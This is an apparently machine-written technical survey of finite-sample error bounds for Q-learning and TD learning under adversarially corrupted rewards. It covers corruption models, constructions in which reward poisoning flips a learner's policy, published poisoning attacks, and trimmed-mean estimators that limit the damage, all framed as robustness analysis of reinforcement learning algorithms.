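# Finite-sample guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning on adversarially corrupted data

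## Q-learning, temporal-difference learning and what a finite-sample guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards. It acts, receives a number that scores the action, moves to a new situation and acts again. Model-free methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate the value of each action directly from records of these steps, without first estimating how the environment behaves. A finite-sample guarantee for such a method is a theorem that bounds its error after T samples, either on average or with a stated probability.

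Theorems of this kind usually assume that the recorded rewards and transitions are true. In practice, some may be false. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, mention malicious human feedback, fake users of recommendation systems and tampered sensors in vehicles. The study of how much of a guarantee still holds when an adversary falsifies a fraction of the data combines two older fields, stochastic approximation (solving equations from noisy evaluations) and robust statistics (estimation from partly bad data). The guarantees for true data come first, because results for corrupted data make sense only in comparison with them.

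### Values and the Bellman operator

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. In a state s, the learner takes an action a, receives a reward with mean R(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ).

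The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and later actions follow the policy. Q*(s,a) is the highest Q(s,a) that any policy can attain. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state.

Q* is the one table that the Bellman optimality operator B leaves unchanged. B turns any table Q into another:

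(BQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (average over s′ of the largest Q(s′,a′)).

Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. When B acts on both, the rewards cancel in the difference, neither a maximum nor an average can widen a gap, and the factor γ narrows it. Hence

‖BQ₁ − BQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute entry. A map with this property is a γ-contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads there from any start; at γ = 0.9, 22 applications cut the error tenfold. The contraction also settles what a wrong reward function costs. If every mean reward is off by at most b, the fixed point moves by at most b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1−γ).

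### Learning from single transitions

A learner that knows neither R nor P cannot compute B. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, puts one observed transition in the place of the average. After action a in state s, reward r and arrival in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · (largest Q(s′,a′)) ].

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, two actions, "stay" and "move", and rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The current table has 5 for staying in state 1, 4 for moving from it, 6 for staying in state 2 and 3 for moving from it. The learner moves from state 1, collects a reward of 1 and arrives in state 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the entry for moving from state 1 rises from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 4.24. The other three entries do not change.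 If the reward had been recorded as 1,001, the entry would have risen to 104.24, although no true value in this problem exceeds 10.

TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, evaluates a fixed policy. It keeps one number per state and applies V(s) ← (1−α)V(s) + α[r + γV(s′)]. This is Q-learning with only one action available, so there is no maximum to take. With V(1) = 4 and V(2) = 6, the transition above again gives an updated value of 4.24.

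A single target is noisy, but for a fixed table its average over repeated draws equals the matching entry of BQ. The clean-data theorems depend on this because errors that average to zero cancel as samples accumulate, whereas falsified rewards can introduce errors that do not average to zero.

The step size α strongly affects how fast the errors cancel. The obvious choice, 1/k at the k-th update, works badly, as Wainwright (2019) explains in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*. Each update removes only a fraction (1−γ)/k of what is left of the starting error, so about k^(−(1−γ)) of it remains after k updates. At γ = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes ten billion updates, compared with 90 for the rescaled step 1/(1+(1−γ)k).

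### Which entries receive data

Under synchronous sampling, a simulator supplies an independent transition for every state-action pair in each round, and the learner updates the whole table at once. T then counts rounds, each of which uses as many samples as the table has entries. Under asynchronous sampling, the learner follows a single trajectory generated by a fixed behaviour policy and at each step updates only the entry for the pair it is visiting. Most data from real systems are trajectories of this kind.

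The bounds depend on two properties of the path. The minimum visitation probability λ_min (μ_min in several papers) is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the starting pair has little effect on the distribution of the current pair. Formally, that distribution must be within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, whatever the starting pair. In the two-state example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses "move" with probability 1/50 and every action has its intended effect. The path spends half its time in each state, so each "move" pair takes up 1% of the steps and λ_min = 0.01. A record of 100,000 steps holds only about 1,000 samples for such a pair. The mixing time is 18 steps.

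### Rates for true data

For synchronous Q-learning with rewards of size at most 1, Wainwright's worst-case bound on the largest error in the table after T rounds is of order (1−γ)^(−5/2)/√T, up to constants and logarithms. On the same scale, 1/((1−γ)⁵η²) rounds are enough to reach accuracy η. He suspected that the fifth power was too pessimistic for the hardest known problems. He ran simulations on a five-state process built to be difficult, with γ from 0.60 to 0.90. The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy grew as 1/(1−γ) to the power 4.03 with the rescaled step, and 4.07 with a step that shrinks as k^(−3/4).

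Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that the number of rounds Q-learning needs in the worst case grows as the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Their upper bound is 1/((1−γ)⁴η²) rounds, and they constructed a process with four states and two actions on which ordinary Q-learning needs that many, up to logarithmic factors, with either a constant or a rescaled linear step size. The best possible method needs only the third power, which model-based methods and a variance-reduced version of Q-learning achieve.

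The lost factor comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 5 and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. Q-learning feeds this overestimate back into its targets. TD(0) has no maximum, and Li, Cai and colleagues show that it attains the third power without modification. The maximum also makes the recursion nonlinear, which *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning* (2025) gives as one reason Q-learning is harder to analyse than TD.

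On a single path, uneven visits further increase the number of samples needed. Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, obtained an error of order √τ/((1−γ)^(5/2) λ_min √T), plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. They thought the dependence on τ was inevitable, and left open whether the dependence on λ_min came from the algorithm or from their proof. A few months later Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, reduced the factor 1/λ_min² in the sample count to 1/λ_min, and showed that slow mixing adds only a fixed number of initial steps, whatever the target accuracy. Li, Cai and colleagues then reduced the horizon dependence to the fourth power for the asynchronous case too.

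Li, Wei and colleagues give the same bound for TD on a single path as for Q-learning. Bhandari and colleagues (2018) and Srikant and Ying (2019) had earlier analyzed TD with linear function approximation. They measured a weighted mean-square error rather than the largest error, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others.

The table gives the orders of magnitude for rewards of size at most 1. Its last column uses γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 (1% of the largest possible value), and the example's λ_min = 0.01 and τ = 18.

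| Source | Learner and sampling | T for error η, without constants and logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wainwright | Q-learning, synchronous | 1/((1−γ)⁵η²) | 10⁷ rounds |
| Li, Cai and colleagues | Q-learning, synchronous | 1/((1−γ)⁴η²) | 10⁶ rounds |
| Li, Cai and colleagues | TD(0), synchronous | 1/((1−γ)³η²) | 10⁵ rounds |
| Qu and Wierman | Q-learning, asynchronous | τ/(λ_min²(1−γ)⁵η²) | 1.8 × 10¹² steps |
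| Li, Wei and colleagues | Q-learning and TD(0), asynchronous | 1/(λ_min(1−γ)⁵η²) + τ/(λ_min(1−γ)) | 10⁹ + 18,000 steps |

These figures show how the required number of samples scales, but they should not be used to plan sample sizes because they omit large constants. Qu and Wierman, unusually, give theirs. With these constants and a failure probability of 5%, the two-state example needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps, some twenty million times the entry in the table. The bound stays above 10, the largest possible initial error for an all-zero Q-table, until about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. Actual learning is far quicker. In Wainwright's synchronous simulations with γ = 0.9, the average error fell below 0.14 within a million rounds. A finite-sample guarantee of this type is good evidence of which quantities matter and how strongly, but it is a poor guide to the number of samples needed.

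When the data are uncorrupted, there is little difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds with high probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so an error bound of η that fails with probability at most η(1−γ) implies an average error of at most 2η. The entry of 104.24 in the example shows why this does not always follow when recorded rewards can take any size.

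### What it means to preserve a guarantee

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, supply the pattern that most later claims follow. Their adversary may falsify the rewards in a fraction ε of the rounds. For a modified synchronous Q-learning algorithm, with true rewards of size at most r̄ and ε below 1/16, they prove that with high probability the largest error after T rounds is at most of order

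‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞/T + r̄/((1−γ)^(5/2)√T) + r̄√ε/(1−γ),

again without logarithms. The starting error fades quickly. The middle part is the statistical term, which is what the learner would face with true data. The last part is the corruption term, and no amount of further data reduces it. The size of the falsified rewards appears nowhere: a recorded reward of 1,001 and one of a billion lead to the same bound. In this sense a guarantee is preserved when the statistical term is the one for true data and the added corruption term depends on ε but not on the falsified values.

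The corruption term can still be the larger of the two. At γ = 0.9, r̄ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it equals 1 ignoring constants, which is ten times the target accuracy of 0.1 used above. Reducing it to 0.1 would require ε = 0.0001, or one corrupted record in ten thousand.

In the statistical term, 1/(1−γ) appears to the power 5/2, as in the clean-data bounds of Wainwright and of Qu and Wierman. Li, Cai and colleagues prove a sharper bound, with error of order (1−γ)^(−2)/√T, which requires fewer samples by a factor of 1/(1−γ). That factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Maity and Mitra (2026) describe their rate as minimax optimal "up to polynomial factors in 1/(1−γ)", but those factors account for most of the samples needed when the horizon is long.

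The same caution applies to λ_min. The statistical term in the 2026 algorithm's error grows as λ_min^(−3/2), even in the easier case where each state is drawn independently, while Qu and Wierman's grows as λ_min^(−1) on a correlated path. At λ_min = 0.01, the difference is a factor of 10 in error, or 100 in the number of samples needed for a given error. Li, Wei and colleagues' error grows only as λ_min^(−1/2), which makes the difference from the 2026 algorithm a factor of 10,000 in samples.

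## What the adversary can change, and how ordinary learning fails

The error bound for modified Q-learning holds against an adversary who may change rewards by any amount in at most a fraction ε of the rounds. In other papers, the adversary may corrupt every round, send the learner to a different state, or distribute a fixed total amount of corruption across rounds however it likes. Two guarantees with the same ε can therefore protect against very different kinds of corruption, so judging a guarantee has to start with its corruption model.

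### How often, and how much in total

The oldest model comes from the statistician Peter Huber. An independent coin flip decides whether each sample is true:

recorded reward ~ (1−ε) · (true distribution at (s,a)) + ε · (adversary's distribution at (s,a)).

The adversary chooses the false rewards, but chance determines when it can insert them. In the synchronous version that Maity and Mitra use in their 2024 paper, each round is open to corruption with probability ε, and in such a round the adversary can corrupt the rewards of every state-action pair at once. Over 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.01, about 100 are corrupted, with a standard deviation of about 10.

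Under strong contamination, the adversary picks which rounds to falsify instead of leaving the choice to chance. It knows the environment and sees the learner's observations. The only limit is that, for every t, at most εt of the first t rounds are false. At ε = 0.01, the adversary cannot falsify any of the first 99 rounds, but if it falsifies none of the first 9,900, it can falsify all of the next 100.

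An adversary who can choose which samples to corrupt can do more damage, even if the values it inserts are not unusual. Suppose a reward is 100 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. A strong adversary with ε = 0.01 can overwrite nearly every 100 with a 0, which brings the mean of the data close to 0. A Huber adversary with the same ε who inserts zeros replaces only one in a hundred of those rewards, which lowers the mean to 0.99.

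The strong model is in substance the more powerful one, as Maity and Mitra say, but a guarantee for strong contamination covers Huber contamination only at a somewhat larger ε, because a Huber adversary exceeds the count εt about half the time by chance. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) shows that, with high probability, at most (3/2)·(εn + (32/3)·log(24/δ)) of n samples are false, where δ is the failure probability allowed for the estimator. For n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 249 samples, or 2.5%. The bound is loose, since three standard deviations above the mean would be only 130.

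Work on regret, which is the reward a learner loses relative to the best policy while it is still learning, usually limits the total instead. If c_t is the size of the change in round t, the budget model requires

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ C.

If no single change exceeds 1, falsifying a fraction ε of T rounds uses at most εT of the budget C, so C ≈ εT. This conversion fails when changes are unbounded, since recording a single reward as 1,001 instead of 1 uses 1,000 of the budget. Fixing C also differs from fixing ε as T grows. A budget of 100 is 1% of 10,000 rounds but 0.01% of a million, so a theorem with a fixed C applies to data that become cleaner as they accumulate, while one with a fixed ε allows the same fraction to be corrupted however large T is.

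Studies of attacks often limit the size of each change but not the number of changes. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker alter every reward by at most Δ. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker rewrite any reward in a fixed dataset, and measures the size of the attack by a norm of the list of changes. This size corresponds to C if the norm is the sum of absolute changes, and to Δ if it is the largest absolute change.

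### What the adversary touches and knows

Besides corrupting rewards, an adversary may falsify the record of the next state while the learner continues from the true one. An adversary with access to the environment can change the transition itself, so the learner moves to a different state and collects its later data from there. Replacing the learner's chosen action has a similar effect.

In Q-learning, a false next state does less immediate harm than a false reward because it affects the target only through γ times a value already in the table. If those values lie between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, a false next state moves the target by at most 9, whereas a false reward can move it by any amount.

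Adversaries also differ in what they know. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the attacker sees the learner's current Q-table, the transition and the true reward before choosing each change. They call an attack non-adaptive if it ignores the Q-table and uses only the state, the action and the next state. A guarantee is stronger if it holds against a better-informed adversary, but an attack is more worrying if it needs less information.

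The table compares the models for rewards over 10,000 rounds. The parameters give each model a total change of about 100, provided no single change under Huber or strong contamination exceeds 1.

| Model | Condition | False rounds | Largest single change | What the adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, ε = 0.01 | Each round is false with probability ε | About 100 | No limit | The inserted values |
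| Strong, ε = 0.01 | At most εt false among the first t, for every t | At most 100 | No limit | Rounds and values, after seeing the data |
| Budget, C = 100 | Sizes of all changes add up to at most C | Any number | 100 | Rounds and sizes |
| Per-step bound, Δ = 0.01 | Every change is at most Δ | Up to 10,000 | 0.01 | The change in every round |

### Robustness against other troubles

Much work on "robust" reinforcement learning assumes that the data are true. In 2021 Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, considered a learner that receives honest samples from one environment, such as a simulator, and must perform well in a similar one. Around the unknown transition distribution p of the sampled environment they place the set of all distributions

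(1−u)·p + u·q, with q arbitrary and u chosen by the designer,

and they seek the policy that does best in the worst environment of the set. The formula is Huber's. In Huber's model, however, the mixture describes the data, and here it describes the places where the policy may have to work. The field's name for this second problem is distributional robustness.

Restated for rewards, their algorithm replaces Q-learning's target with

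r + γ·[(1−u)·V(s′) + u·(lowest V of any state)],

where V(s) is the largest entry for state s. In the earlier two-state example, with u = 0.1, the target for moving from state 1 drops from 6.4 to 6.31. Wang and Zou prove that the number of samples needed matches, up to a constant, the one that Li, Wei and colleagues found for ordinary Q-learning on a single path. The bound has no corruption term, because the data are clean, though the table it approaches is that of the worst environment and not Q*. The observed reward still enters the target untouched. A reward falsely recorded as 1,001 produces a target of 1,006.31, so distributional robustness of this kind gives no protection against false rewards.

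Attacks on a finished policy are also a separate problem. An attacker who alters a few pixels of a video game can mislead a trained agent about its state without changing the policy.

Honest rewards can also be extreme. Maity and Mitra (2025) assume only that true rewards have a finite mean and variance, which allows heavy tails, meaning rare but enormous values. An ordinary average of such rewards still converges to the true mean, although large errors along the way are more likely than with well-behaved rewards. If a constant fraction of the rewards is false, the average can converge to a different value. It may be impossible to tell from the record which is happening. Suppose that the true reward is always 0 and a Huber adversary replaces it with 100 with probability 0.01. The observed rewards have the same distribution as honest rewards that equal 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise,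 yet the true mean is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### How Q-learning and TD(0) go wrong

Suppose now that a Huber adversary falsifies rewards and the learner runs ordinary synchronous Q-learning. The recorded reward for a pair (s,a) has mean

R̃(s,a) = (1−ε)·R(s,a) + ε·c(s,a),

where c(s,a) is the mean of the inserted values. As far as Q-learning is concerned, the data come from an honest environment with the same transitions and mean rewards R̃. Maity and Mitra therefore appeal to the standard convergence theorem. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the table converges with probability 1 to the fixed point of a falsified Bellman operator, the one with R̃ in place of R. Q-learning solves the wrong problem correctly, and more data only bring it closer to the wrong answer.

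The error in that answer depends on the size of the inserted values, and it has no upper limit if they are unbounded. If they must lie between 0 and 1, like honest rewards, then R̃ differs from R by at most ε. By the contraction argument, the fixed point then moves by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 0.1 at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. A learner that knows the range of honest rewards can enforce this limit by clipping all rewards to that range. Maity and Mitra point out that discarding large rewards is not guaranteed to work when honest rewards have no upper limit.

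The proof uses a process with five states and two actions, left and right. In state 1, left gives a reward of d and right gives −d. Left then leads to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 5, and right has mirror-image outcomes. States 2 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability p at each step. Otherwise it moves to state 4 or 5, where it remains forever and receives no reward. The expected discounted reward after state 1 is therefore β = γp/(1−γp) for either action, so the true values are β + d for left and β − d for right.

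The adversary acts only in state 1. With probability ε the record shows −x for left and +x for right, where

x = ((2−ε)d + κ)/ε

and κ is any positive number. Take d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 8. The inserted value is (1.99 + 8)/0.01 = 999. The mean recorded reward for left is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999 = −9, and for right it is +9. With γ = 0.9 and p = 5/9, β equals 1 and the values in state 1 are as follows.

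| Action | True mean reward | Recorded mean reward | True value Q* | Limit of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −9 | 2 | −8 |
| Right | −1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Both entries are wrong by 10, which is 2d + κ, and the best action has flipped from left to right. Since the adversary chooses κ, it can make the error arbitrarily large. A small ε does not prevent this, because the adversary can make up for rarer insertions by inserting larger values. At ε = 0.001, inserting 9,999 has the same effect.

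The error in the table is larger than the harm to the policy here, because an agent that goes right instead of left loses 2, not 10. Flipping the action is also much easier than causing an error of 10, since any inserted value above 99 is enough. But if the adversary could only insert values between −1 and 1, the action would flip only when more than half the rounds were false.

With a constant step size of α = 0.1, each false round lowers the entry for left by 100 and raises the entry for right by 100, and each honest round that follows removes a tenth of the remaining displacement. The entries stay in the wrong order for about 44 rounds. If one round in a hundred is false, the learner ranks the wrong action higher roughly 36% of the time, and the long-run average of each entry is still off by 10.

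All this follows because changing one of n numbers by D changes their mean by D/n, so an adversary who can choose D freely can move the mean anywhere by altering a single number. For example, ninety-nine rewards of 1 and one of −999 have a mean of −9, although their median is 1. An entry of the Q-table has the same weakness because it is a weighted average of past targets. The effect of a single outlier of fixed size fades as n grows, but the effect of a fixed fraction of outliers doesn't, because their number grows in proportion to the uncorrupted data.

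Q-learning then spreads the damage, because it uses each entry to compute targets for others. In the earlier example, a false reward of 1,001 raised the entry for moving from state 1 to 104.24. If the learner next moves from state 2 back to state 1 and earns an uncorrupted reward of 0, the target is 0.9 × 104.24 ≈ 93.8, and the entry for moving from state 2 rises from 3 to 12.1. This uncorrupted transition has pushed a second entry above the ceiling of 10, and deleting the false record afterwards would not correct either entry.

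TD(0) fails in the same way. In the 2025 paper Maity and Mitra treat the common case in which the estimated value of a state is a weighted sum of features, so that the algorithm learns the weights. Suppose the adversary inserts a fixed number for each state. The weights then converge to

(1−ε)·(weights learned from true rewards) + ε·(weights learned from the inserted values alone),

and for any weights whatever the adversary can find insertions that make them the limit. Their simulation at ε = 0.001 illustrates how large the mean-square error can become.

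Suppose TD(0) has one weight for each of two states, every step under the policy leads to either state with equal probability, every reward is 1, and γ = 0.9. Both states then have a value of 10. To make TD(0) converge to 0 for the first state and 20 for the second, the adversary needs mean rewards of −9 and 11. At ε = 0.001, it can get them by inserting rewards of −9,999 in the first state and 10,001 in the second. The average recorded reward over both states is still 1 in expectation, so checking only that average would not reveal the attack.

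The adversary has the same control over tabular Q-learning. Ma and colleagues showed that, for given transitions, every Q-table is the fixed point for exactly one reward function:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · (average over s′ of the largest Q(s′,a′)).

An adversary who wants a particular table can compute the reward function that produces it and choose c(s,a) so that R̃ equals that function. The adversary can therefore set every entry in the table, which is more than the five-state example shows.

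### The cost of steering a learner

The failure theorems followed several years of research into how little corruption an attacker needs to force a policy on a learner. Ma and colleagues attacked a learner that estimates rewards and transitions from a fixed dataset and then solves the estimated problem. Although that learner is model-based, the attack uses the correspondence between rewards and Q-tables, and changing rewards alone is always enough to make the attacker's policy optimal. Their smallest experiment had two states and four records, with a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. Swapping the ones and zeros made moving the best action in both states. This corrupted all four records, although each false reward was an ordinary value.

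The attack on a simulated vehicle used much subtler changes. The attacker altered the rewards in 400 records by a root mean square of 0.04, compared with about 5.6 for the rewards themselves, and the learned controller drove close to a destination the attacker had chosen. Detecting isolated outliers would be of little use against such an attack. Ma and colleagues could also obtain sparse attacks, which alter only a small part of the data, by minimising the sum of absolute changes.

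They show that the smallest sum sufficient for a successful attack is at least (1−γ)·G·n_min/2 and at most (1+γ)·G·T/2. Here G is the most by which the attacker's preferred action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus a safety margin; n_min is the smallest number of records for any state-action pair; and T is the number of records in the dataset. If every pair keeps its share of the records, the sum needed therefore grows in proportion to the length of the dataset.

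Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, treated falsified costs (rewards with the sign reversed) as a problem of deception in security and developed a theory of how the falsification degrades the learned result. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack changes the cost based only on the current state and action. This restriction means Q-learning still converges, which simplifies the analysis, but it also makes the attack considerably less efficient.

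Zhang and colleagues let each change depend on the learner's table as well, so the falsified rewards may never have a stable mean. They still prove that if each change is at most Δ, every entry of the Q-table eventually stays within Δ/(1−γ) of Q*. The bound is tight, since adding Δ to every reward attains it. If this error is less than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state, the learner still finds the optimal policy. The same test applies to any bound on the largest error in a table. For example, errors of up to 1 can reverse the order of two actions unless their values differ by more than 2.

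They also derived a size of change that is always enough for the attacker to succeed, and computed both thresholds for a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. The goal was at the right end, and the attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall at the left end. Changes below 0.0069 could not enforce this in the long run, while changes above 0.132 certainly could. An attack with changes of 0.1 also succeeded in the experiments, so the upper threshold is not tight.

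Adaptive attacks, which watch the learner's table, were much faster than non-adaptive ones when the attacker could make large changes. With changes of up to 0.2, a non-adaptive attack left the learner off the desired policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps, and the best non-adaptive attacks Zhang and colleagues found improved only slightly with larger changes. With changes of up to 1, an adaptive attack needed about 30 steps, and a version refined by reinforcement learning needed 13. With changes of up to 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage. The learner in these experiments used a constant step size of 0.9, so each update replaced nine tenths of a table entry's old value. The step counts are therefore weak evidence about learners that average over a long history.

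The adaptive attack is fast because the attacker uses false rewards to steer the learner towards a chosen state, by making the actions that lead there look attractive, and then to change which actions it prefers in that state. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps this takes grows polynomially with the number of states, if the attacker targets few states and can change the rewards enough. Their bound for the non-adaptive attack grows exponentially, and their simulations showed the same pattern. Steering works only on a learner that chooses its own actions, because false rewards cannot change which state-action pairs receive data under synchronous sampling or on a path generated by a fixed behaviour policy.

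Later attacks relied less on inside knowledge. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers any learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate, in problems that restart after a fixed number of steps. When rewards are unbounded, an attacker can impose any policy by falsifying rewards, with total contamination of order √T. When rewards are bounded, neither falsifying rewards nor replacing actions is enough on its own to guarantee success. An attacker who does both can guarantee it, again with total contamination of order √T, and needs no knowledge of the environment.

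The attacker needs much less corruption than with a fixed dataset because an efficient learner soon stops trying actions that look inferior. An attacker who makes every unwanted action look inferior has to corrupt data only on the rare occasions when the learner tries one. For T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000, apart from constants, while an adversary with ε = 0.01 and changes of size 1 has a budget of C ≈ εT = 10,000. Rangi and colleagues' result covers every learner with the best possible regret on true data, so a defence for unbounded rewards cannot keep that regret and also withstand contamination much beyond √T.

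## Replacing the average with an estimate that resists outliers

Ordinary Q-learning fails under corruption because it averages false rewards with genuine ones. The remedy is to estimate the mean reward of each state-action pair by a method that limits the influence of every record. For a single pair, the task is to estimate the mean μ from M recorded rewards. An adversary has falsified a fraction ε of them, and the rest are independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

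The median resists outliers, but it generally doesn't estimate the mean, which Q-learning requires because values are expected sums of rewards. If a reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the median of a long clean record is 0, while the mean is 0.4. Suitable estimators therefore stay close to the average and alter only the extreme terms.

### The trimmed mean

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analyse a variant of the trimmed mean, a classical tool of robust statistics. The user supplies ε and a failure probability δ. The procedure below uses natural logarithms.

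1. Split the M rewards into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and read off two cut-offs, the values at positions ζM/2 and (1−ζ)M/2, where the trimming level is ζ = 8ε + 24·log(4/δ)/M.
3. In the second half, pull every value outside the cut-offs back to the nearer one, then average.

The formula for ζ needs hundreds of samples, so a small example has to fix the level by hand, here at 20%. Suppose the true mean is 5 and an adversary has put one reward of 1,000 into each half of a record of 20. In sorted order the halves are:

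- first half: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 1,000
- second half: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 1,000

The second and eighth values of the first half give cut-offs of 4 and 6. After values outside this range are moved to the nearest cut-off, the second half is 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, so the trimmed mean is 5.1. The ordinary average of all 20 rewards is 104.4. If both false rewards were a million, the ordinary average would be about 100,000 and the trimmed mean would still be 5.1.

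The protection fails if the adversary can set a cut-off. With three false rewards of 1,000 in the first half instead of one, the eighth value would be 1,000, so the false reward in the second half would enter the average in full. The trimming level must therefore exceed the share of false values in the first half, which reaches 2ε if the adversary puts all the false values there. The factor 8 in the formula leaves room for this and for sampling error in the quantiles.

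Splitting the record makes the proof easier, because the uncorrupted values in the average are then independent of those that set the cut-offs, but it is not essential. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) analyses the classical version, which discards the k smallest and k largest of all M values and averages the rest. It sets k to εM, rounded down, plus log(4/δ), rounded up. For 10,000 rewards and ε = δ = 0.01, this discards 106 values at each end, or about 1%, whereas Lugosi and Mendelson's level is 9.4%.

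### Where the square root comes from

Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error of their estimator is at most of order

σ·(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/M)).

The second part is the statistical term, and no estimator can improve on its order even if the data are clean and normally distributed. The ordinary average does not achieve this order when rewards are heavy-tailed. If we assume only finite variance, the best error it can guarantee is of order σ/√(δM). At δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 1,000σ/√M, compared with about 4σ/√M for the trimmed mean, ignoring constants. Trimming is therefore useful even without an adversary, especially in Q-learning, where the estimates for all state-action pairs must hold at once, so δ has to be tiny.

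The first part is the corruption term. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share p of the honest rewards lies further than σ/√p from the mean. A cut-off that leaves a share ε of them outside is therefore at most σ/√ε from the mean, or 10σ at ε = 0.01. False values beyond the cut-off are replaced by the cut-off. Since they make up a share ε of the data, they shift the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Moving the honest rewards in the tails to the cut-off causes an error of the same order, because a tail with probability ε contributes at most σ√ε to the mean.

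No cleverer method can remove this term if finite variance is all that the learner can assume. To see why, consider two environments:

- In environment A, the reward is always 0, so the mean is 0.
- In environment B, the reward is σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so the mean is σ√ε and the variance is σ²(1−ε).

In A, a Huber adversary inserts σ/√ε whenever the coin flip allows it. In B, the adversary inserts fresh draws from the honest distribution, which leaves the reward distribution unchanged. The recorded rewards then have the same distribution in both environments, and so does the output of any estimator. No answer can be closer than σ√ε/2 to both means, so in at least one environment the error is at least σ√ε/2 with probability at least 1/2, however many samples the learner collects. The previous section's pair of indistinguishable records, in which a reward of 100 appears once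 in a hundred rounds, is this construction with σ = 10 and ε = 0.01.

A strong adversary can have the same effect by hiding true values instead of inserting false ones. Lugosi and Mendelson use a reward that is 0 with probability 1−ε and σ/√ε or −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each. Overwriting every positive reward with 0 uses only about half of the permitted corruptions, lowers the mean of the data by σ√ε/2, and leaves data that could have come from an uncorrupted environment without positive rewards. A later section shows that the limit carries over to Q*, multiplied by the effective horizon.

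### Assumptions that lower the limit

The construction depends on a rare honest reward as large as σ/√ε. An assumption that rules out such rewards also lowers the unavoidable error. Let ν_p be the p-th root of the average of |reward − μ|ᵖ, so that ν₂ = σ. If ν_p is finite, the largest value that a reward can take with probability ε is about ν_p/ε^(1/p) away from the mean. Multiplying by ε gives an error of order

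ν_p · ε^(1−1/p).

Oliveira and colleagues prove that the corruption term of their trimmed mean has this order for every p ≥ 1, and that this order is the best possible. The estimator does not need p as an input, so its error is smaller when the rewards have lighter tails than expected.

Sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution, have ν_p of order σ√p. Setting p = log(1/ε) gives an error of order σε√(log(1/ε)). Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can improve on this order for some sub-Gaussian distributions. They also cite a proof that the order is ε for normally distributed data under Huber contamination.

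| What is known about honest rewards | Order of the corruption term | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment p = 1.5 (variance may be infinite) | ν₁.₅ · ε^(1/3) | 0.22 ν₁.₅ | 0.046 ν₁.₅ |
| Finite variance | σ√ε | 0.1 σ | 0.01 σ |
| Finite fourth moment | ν₄ · ε^(3/4) | 0.032 ν₄ | 0.001 ν₄ |
| Sub-Gaussian | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 σ | 0.0003 σ |
| Normal, Huber contamination | σε | 0.01 σ | 0.0001 σ |
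| Range of width w | wε | 0.01 w | 0.0001 w |
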